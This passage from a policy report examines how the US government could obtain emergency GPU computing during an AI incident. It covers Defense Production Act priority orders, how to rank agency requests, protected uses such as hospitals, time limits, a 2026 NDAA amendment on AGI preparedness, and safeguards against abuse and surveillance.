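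A developer might first report an AI incident to the government's AI testing centre, its cyber agency, the FBI or the Pentagon, depending on where it has contacts. A 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents gives the FBI the lead in pursuing attackers and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in protecting victims, but an AI incident may not involve an attacker.

Officials should be able to declare an incident before they are certain of its cause. A duty officer at the cyber agency could activate the first 512 GPUs for 72 hours under the standby contract, and a cabinet secretary could approve anything larger or longer. For compulsory orders, an executive order already requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine in writing that a civilian programme is necessary for national defence. It also makes the Commerce Department responsible for overseeing orders for most industrial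 goods and services.

Ranking the requests is harder because harm is not a factor in the existing rules. When two orders have the same rating, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date first. If the dates match, it fills the one it received first. An agency could therefore move ahead of another with the same rating by requesting delivery a day earlier.

A better ranking would put the investigators first, because their findings determine which code to check and whether the substitute has the same fault. They would get their 512 GPUs. The substitute would get 1,140, or 60 percent of what it needs, to serve users whose work protects lives or essential services. The remaining 348 would be used to check code, a ten-week job that would then take 43 weeks, so the cyber agency would have to begin with the systems most exposed to attack. The official who makes these choices should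 not run any of the agencies requesting machines. White House national security staff could make them with technical advice from the testing centre, and agencies should be able to appeal within hours.

**A rated order can displace other customers.** If the government issues one for the missing 1,912 GPUs, the supplier has to postpone unrated work and can largely choose whose. A cloud company would probably try harder to protect its largest customers than a regional hospital, and Title I contains no general exemption for hospitals or banks. Dodge cites experts who warned US auditors that priority orders for scarce chips could hurt makers of lifesaving medical equipment.

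The government should give cloud providers a list of protected uses, such as hospitals, emergency calls, payments and power grids. Only a cabinet secretary should be able to override these protections, in writing and after consulting the affected service's regulator. Providers often do not know what their customers are running, so customers would have to register essential work in advance. Someone would also have to check these claims, because any customer would benefit from being listed.

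The activation should end after 30 days unless an official renews it, and the provider then takes its machines back. A different official should decide on renewal, because the one who started the activation may be reluctant to admit that the emergency is over. Each job can also end separately. The investigators finish when they have tested a fix and saved their evidence. The code checkers finish when the remaining systems can wait for ordinary maintenance, and the substitute service ends when a permanent one replaces it. Customers with essential work get their machines back first. The provider then confirms that it has deleted the government's data, and the agencies publish what they used and what went wrong.

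American plans leave most of these choices open. The AI Action Plan does not name the official who would invoke priority access, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not assign AI incident response to anyone. The blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve left a future office to define the triggers for using it.

### The June 2026 amendment

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a proposal in Congress, would have made the Defense Department answer some of these questions by adding an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the annual defence bill. The amendment defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. The department's chief digital and AI officer would run exercises on possible AI crises and write response plans describing how the department would work with AI developers, "compute cluster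 providers" and government officials in an acute crisis.

The officer would also have to identify gaps in the department's legal authority, relationships and staff. This may be the most useful duty, because the computing reserve's 2024 exercise found that agencies could need months to get permission to share their machines. But the amendment would apply only to the Defense Department. It would not reserve or fund any machines, or settle how a civilian agency could ask for help.

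Whether the House adopted Harrigan's text is uncertain. According to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*, the Rules Committee allowed more than 300 amendments to go forward and blocked others. The House had passed its bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate armed services committee's version. If the House did adopt Harrigan's text, it would still have to survive negotiations with the Senate. Cohen reported that the final text was likely to appear on 7 December.

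If the proposal fails, the Pentagon still has a broader duty to prepare for advanced AI. The previous year's defence law required it to set up a steering committee of senior officials by April 2026 and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed. They also note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only quarterly. The report must cover policy, risks and foreign competitors, but the law does not specifically require a plan for emergency computing.

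### Surveillance, favours and fuel prices

Governments have often stretched the Defense Production Act. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries and have widened the meaning of national defence. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to the Act to try to lower fuel prices, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that experts were sceptical. The same month, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money going to a pipeline that would carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

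These cases involve subsidies rather than priority orders, but officials would face a similar temptation with orders for computing. An agency that has run out of GPUs for ordinary work could call its shortage an emergency. Officials could also place disruptive orders with a cloud company they dislike, or spare one whose owners support the government.

Emergency access also creates a risk of surveillance, because the logs of a withdrawn chatbot contain the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the incident. Staff searching those logs for a model's misbehaviour could also look for a person's opinions. One amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would bar the Pentagon from paying for AI used in domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it, but it would not bar other departments from doing so. Every emergency contract should therefore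 limit the use of incident data to the incident, and a priority order should entitle the government only to empty machines, not to the displaced customers' data.

H.R. 7688 would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also stop the President from controlling the general distribution of a material for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the President personally reported to Congress that it was essential (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

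The first investigation of a suspicious model can run under a standby contract, without a declared emergency. It is reasonable to require a declaration before the government takes machines from unwilling providers, but this is not much protection by itself, because US presidents can renew national emergencies every year. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has been renewed for more than four decades. A year is also far too long for emergency powers over computing to last. The British limit of 30 days, with an early vote in Parliament, would be better.

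Abuse would be easier to recognise if governments published the conditions for using these powers. A government could announce, for example, that it will compel providers to give it priority only when an AI incident threatens life, critical infrastructure or an essential public service, and when its contracts cannot supply enough machines. It could still keep the technical thresholds secret so that attackers could not stay just below them.

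Computing is also easier to audit than most emergency supplies. The provider's software can record who ran each job on the emergency machines, how many GPU-hours it used and which customers it displaced. Auditors from outside the responding agencies could check these records and publish the totals within 90 days, leaving out details of unpatched flaws. Agencies should also pay for the machines from their own budgets. At $10 per GPU-hour, 512 GPUs cost about $123,000 a day, so an agency would have good reason to return them when the emergency ended.
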